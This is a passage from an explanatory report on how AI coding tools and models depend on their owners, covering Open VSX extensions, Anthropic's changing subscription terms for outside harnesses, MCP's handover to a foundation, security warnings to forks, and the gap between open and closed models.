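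But publishers don't have to put their extensions on Open VSX. After Cursor switched registries, a customer of the chip maker STMicroelectronics lost the extension for programming its STM32 chips and asked the company to publish it on Open VSX (noahl, in *Publishing STM32 Extension to open-vsx.org for support for VSCode forks (Cursor, VSCodium)*). Another forum member guessed that the company had no plans to do so.

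A registry also has to keep impostors out. Mascellino (2026), in *Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data*, reports that 77 counterfeit extensions on Open VSX were contacting the same outside address, and that 19 of them collected information about users' identities and private projects. Impersonation may be easier when the real publisher isn't on Open VSX, since someone searching for its extension would find only the fake. Still, Open VSX has replaced far more of Microsoft's Marketplace than Amazon did of Google's Play Store, partly because most extensions run in the forks without changes.

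### Who may use Claude, and through which program?

A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that sends the model instructions and carries out its commands. OpenCode is an open-source harness, so anyone can fork it. But when people use it with Claude, the requests go to Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic decides whether to answer them.

Developers can pay for Claude through a subscription, which has a fixed monthly price and usage limits, or through the API, which charges for each token. Anthropic has several times changed who may use the much cheaper subscriptions.

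| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Cut most of the Claude capacity it sold directly to Windsurf |
| August 2025 | Ended OpenAI's access to the Claude API |
| January 2026 | Blocked OpenCode and similar tools from using Claude subscriptions |
| April 2026 | Made subscribers pay extra to use outside tools such as OpenClaw |
| May 2026 | Announced a separate monthly credit for outside tools, starting on 15 June |
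| June 2026 | Paused that plan on the day it was due to start |
| October 2026 | Added monthly API credits to some plans |

Anthropic's 2025 cut-offs of access to Claude involved competitors. VentureBeat reports that Windsurf had less than a week's notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. OpenAI lost its own access because Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product. Staff at xAI, another rival, lost access to Claude through Cursor in January 2026.

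OpenCode's case was different because its users were paying customers. It had labelled its requests to Anthropic's servers as coming from Claude Code. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said that such tools caused bugs Anthropic could not diagnose, and that users then blamed the model. Other developers thought the real reason was cost. One estimated that a month of heavy use could cost more than $1,000 through the API, compared with $200 for the most expensive subscription. Anthropic attributed the April change to unsustainable demand, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers*.

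OpenCode's users lost a very large discount, but they could still reach Claude through the API. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor, estimated that heavy users of agents got 15 to 30 times as much for their money from subscriptions as from the API. If so, someone who used all of a $200 subscription got work worth $3,000 to $6,000 at API prices, and the credit planned in May would have covered only $200 of it. Zed had a reason to stress the difference, because it wanted to keep customers who were unhappy about the change. Many subscribers also never come close to their limits, so their discount was smaller.

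### Did customers who threatened to leave get better terms?

OpenCode's developers reduced their dependence on Anthropic without training a model. They worked with OpenAI and, as PiunikaWeb (2026) reported, quickly released a version that accepted ChatGPT subscriptions. Windsurf had similarly directed its users to Google's Gemini. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* describes people who instead keep Anthropic's harness but connect it to cheaper models, including OpenAI's.

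The plan Anthropic announced in May nearly tested whether such alternatives restrain the company. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported angry replies from customers, some of whom claimed to be switching to Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered new business customers two months of free Codex use. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) then announced the pause, so outside tools continued to draw on subscription limits. The timing suggests that the prospect of losing customers contributed to the pause, though complaints alone or trouble with the new billing system could also explain it.

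In October some customers got more than they had under the old terms. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists credits of $100 and $200 for the two Max plans, on top of their usual limits. The cheaper Pro plan gets no credits, although it would have received $20 under the May proposal.

Toolmakers' access is less secure than subscribers'. Anthropic's terms still do not allow outside developers to offer a Claude login in their own programs or to send requests through their users' subscriptions. A business that relies on Anthropic not enforcing these terms could lose its main feature overnight.

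### What can portability rules achieve?

Programmers have made it somewhat easier to switch between coding agents. Zed, JetBrains and others are developing the Agent Client Protocol, a common way to connect editors to these agents. Someone who dislikes a change in Claude's price can try Codex or OpenCode without learning a new editor. But Anthropic can still change the terms on which it sells Claude, whatever protocol editors use.

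Governments have also tried to make switching easier, with the clearest results so far in cloud computing. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor and bans switching fees from January 2027. Google, Amazon and Microsoft dropped their data-transfer fees for departing customers in early 2024, more than a year before the main rules took effect. Customers who leave still have to rewrite any program that depends on services only their old provider offers, which often costs more than the fees did.

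A similar rule for AI would let customers take their documents, conversations and settings with them, but not the model. To protect access to the model, a regulator would have to make its owner supply competitors, and then rule on prices and on which customers the owner could refuse because of a real risk of misuse. Requiring notice before access is cut off would be simpler. If Anthropic had needed to give Windsurf 90 days' notice instead of less than a week's, Windsurf could have arranged another supplier before its users lost anything. Such a rule would need an exception for urgent security problems, and a company might overuse it.

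### A government can cut off access too

In June 2026 Anthropic itself lost control over who could use Mythos 5 and Fable 5 when a US Commerce Department order led it to withdraw both models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that they returned on 1 July, 19 days later, and that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Switching to another American company would therefore have given customers little protection against government orders.

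A business that relies on one model can suffer serious harm in nineteen days, which is too little time to build a replacement. The obvious precaution is to keep an open-weight model ready and test it regularly on real work. This costs money even when nothing goes wrong, and the substitute may do the hardest work badly. A government can also restrict the hosting companies or chips that customers need to run the substitute. The precaution works best for a company that has its own machines and only needs to keep routine work going for a few weeks.

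### What did Anthropic give up with MCP?

Some infrastructure is easy to copy but useless unless other people use the same version. MCP, for example, gives AI programs a common way to connect to other software, so the maker of a calendar can write one connector that works with Claude, ChatGPT and many others. Anyone may change a copy of the specification, but the calendar's connector may not work with the changed version. Network effects therefore protect a standard from forks even more strongly than they protect a program like uv.

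Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. RedMonk recalls that competing companies were already treating it as the standard by January 2025, but Anthropic did not hand it to a neutral foundation until that December. Google took about as long to hand over Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing servers. RedMonk thinks Google had a better reason to wait, because Kubernetes still had several rivals at the time, while MCP was already the standard.

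The new owner is the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block as part of the Linux Foundation. Its board decides on the budget, membership and new projects. MCP's maintainers kept control of the technical work. They come from several companies, but at the time of the transfer, the lead maintainers had created MCP at Anthropic and could overrule the others.

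Anthropic therefore gave up ownership of MCP but kept a good deal of influence over it. It can no longer relicense the standard or move it to a private project by itself, which gives competitors more confidence to build on it. But Anthropic still decides which parts of the standard Claude supports and which connectors to offer Claude's users. If many companies want their products to work with Claude, they may follow Anthropic's choices even when the specification allows others. A change that the maintainers adopted against Anthropic's wishes, and that Claude later had to support, would be better evidence of independence.

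RedMonk argues that companies donate standards mainly to prevent incompatible versions and reassure users. Both reasons applied strongly to MCP, which needed OpenAI and Google to adopt it. They apply less to Bun, which Anthropic still owns, because Bun is useful to Anthropic even if no competitor runs it.

### Do forks hear about security holes in time?

Someone who finds a security hole usually warns the software's maintainers privately so they can fix it before attackers learn of it. AI companies now find many such holes and have to choose whom to help. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave selected companies and the Linux Foundation early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so they could search important software for weaknesses.

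Suppose one of these searches finds a security hole in Redis code written before Valkey split off. Valkey probably has the same hole. If the finder warns only Redis, Valkey's developers learn of it when everyone else does, after Redis publishes its fix. Attackers can then study the fix to find the hole, perhaps with an AI model's help. Because Redis's new code has a different licence, Valkey's developers would have to write their own fix in a hurry.

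Outsiders cannot easily tell how often this happens, because the warnings are private. Valkey and OpenTofu have a good chance of getting these warnings early, because the Linux Foundation hosts both and established companies employ many of their developers. Buz has one developer and few known users, so it probably has to wait for the public announcement.

People who find a security flaw could also search active forks for the same faulty code and warn maintainers who have published a private contact and shown that they can keep a secret. Warning every fork would be unsafe, because a project may have thousands of them and an attacker could start one just to receive the warnings. Maintainers of small forks can also search their own code with open-weight models, though these lag behind closed models at finding flaws.

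Closed extensions can also leave forks without security fixes. Kilo's *VS Code forks are facing a grim future* cites a hole in VS Code's Python extension that could let an attacker run code on a programmer's computer. Microsoft quickly fixed it, but Kilo warns that forks without access to current versions could miss such fixes. The Python extension has the MIT licence, however, so anyone may publish the repaired version elsewhere. The danger is greater with the C/C++ extension, because only Microsoft may supply its fixes. After the block, one Cursor user advised others to install an older version of that extension, which would still work but would miss any later security fixes.

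### Why might a copy of last year's model not be enough?

Even if an AI company published each model's weights after a year, its newest model might help its researchers stay ahead. They could use it to write code, run more experiments and train a better model, which would then help them build the next one. A competitor relying on the published weights would be using a model at least a year old, and would also need enough chips to run the experiments.

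There is some evidence for the first step. OpenAI's engineers used GPT-5.6 Sol to cut the cost of serving the model, and Claude agents translated Bun in less than two weeks. These savings are useful, but they do not show that each model speeds up research enough to give its owner a growing lead.

According to Mozilla, the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, and open models lag by an estimated 4.4 months. Closed models can therefore complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If a company's internal models halved its doubling time to 2.75 months, a 4.4-month lag would widen the gap to a factor of about 3. Open developers would have to cut their lag to 2.2 months to keep the gap at 1.74.

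The gap between open and closed models is larger than public comparisons show, because they leave out unreleased models. Suppose a company uses each model internally for three months before selling it. An open model 4.4 months behind the public version would then be 7.4 months behind the one the company's researchers are using, a factor of about 2.5 at the current pace.

So far, the public evidence doesn't show closed companies increasing their lead. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Such trends rarely continue unchanged, but this one is the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right.

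Open developers' ability to compete might not last if it depends on closed companies' releases, as the distillation accusation against Moonshot implies. Nobody could train on answers from a model that its owner never released. But a company that keeps its best model to itself gives up the income from selling access to it, at a time when it needs money for chips. Competition for customers therefore gives companies a strong reason to release their models, at least until they expect to gain more from using them privately.

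### What have public computers achieved?

Governments can reduce the shortage of computing power by paying for machines that researchers share. One of the best results so far is Apertus, the Swiss model, which is documented so completely that people can fully rebuild it. But its largest version has 70 billion weights, one-fortieth as many as Kimi K3, so it does not rival the most capable models.

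The National AI Research Resource, which the US government started as a pilot in 2024, gives academic researchers computing time and other tools, some of them from companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. This helps researchers who could not otherwise afford the work, but it supports Widder, Whittaker and West's point, because a programme meant to widen access still relies partly on the companies that already control that access. Public supercomputers also usually run on chips from the same few suppliers as private ones.

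Software is much easier to share when people already have the machines to run it, as they did with Unix, an operating system from AT&T's Bell Labs. According to Kelkar, AT&T charged universities between $150 and $800 for a licence, and they could run and change Unix on the small computers in their own laboratories. A university today can download a large open-weight model for free but may not be able to afford the chips to retrain it.

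Some groups need data more than they need large computers. Mozilla's report describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster has recordings that a large AI company would find hard to replace, and its licence leaves control of them with the communities that gave them. An open licence could weaken that control, because a company with far more computing power could then use the recordings to build a competing product.

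Public programmes could therefore help groups like this more by paying for moderate amounts of computing time than by trying to match OpenAI's spending. The broadcaster needs a model that can interpret what its listeners say and that nobody else can withdraw, but it doesn't need the best model in the world.
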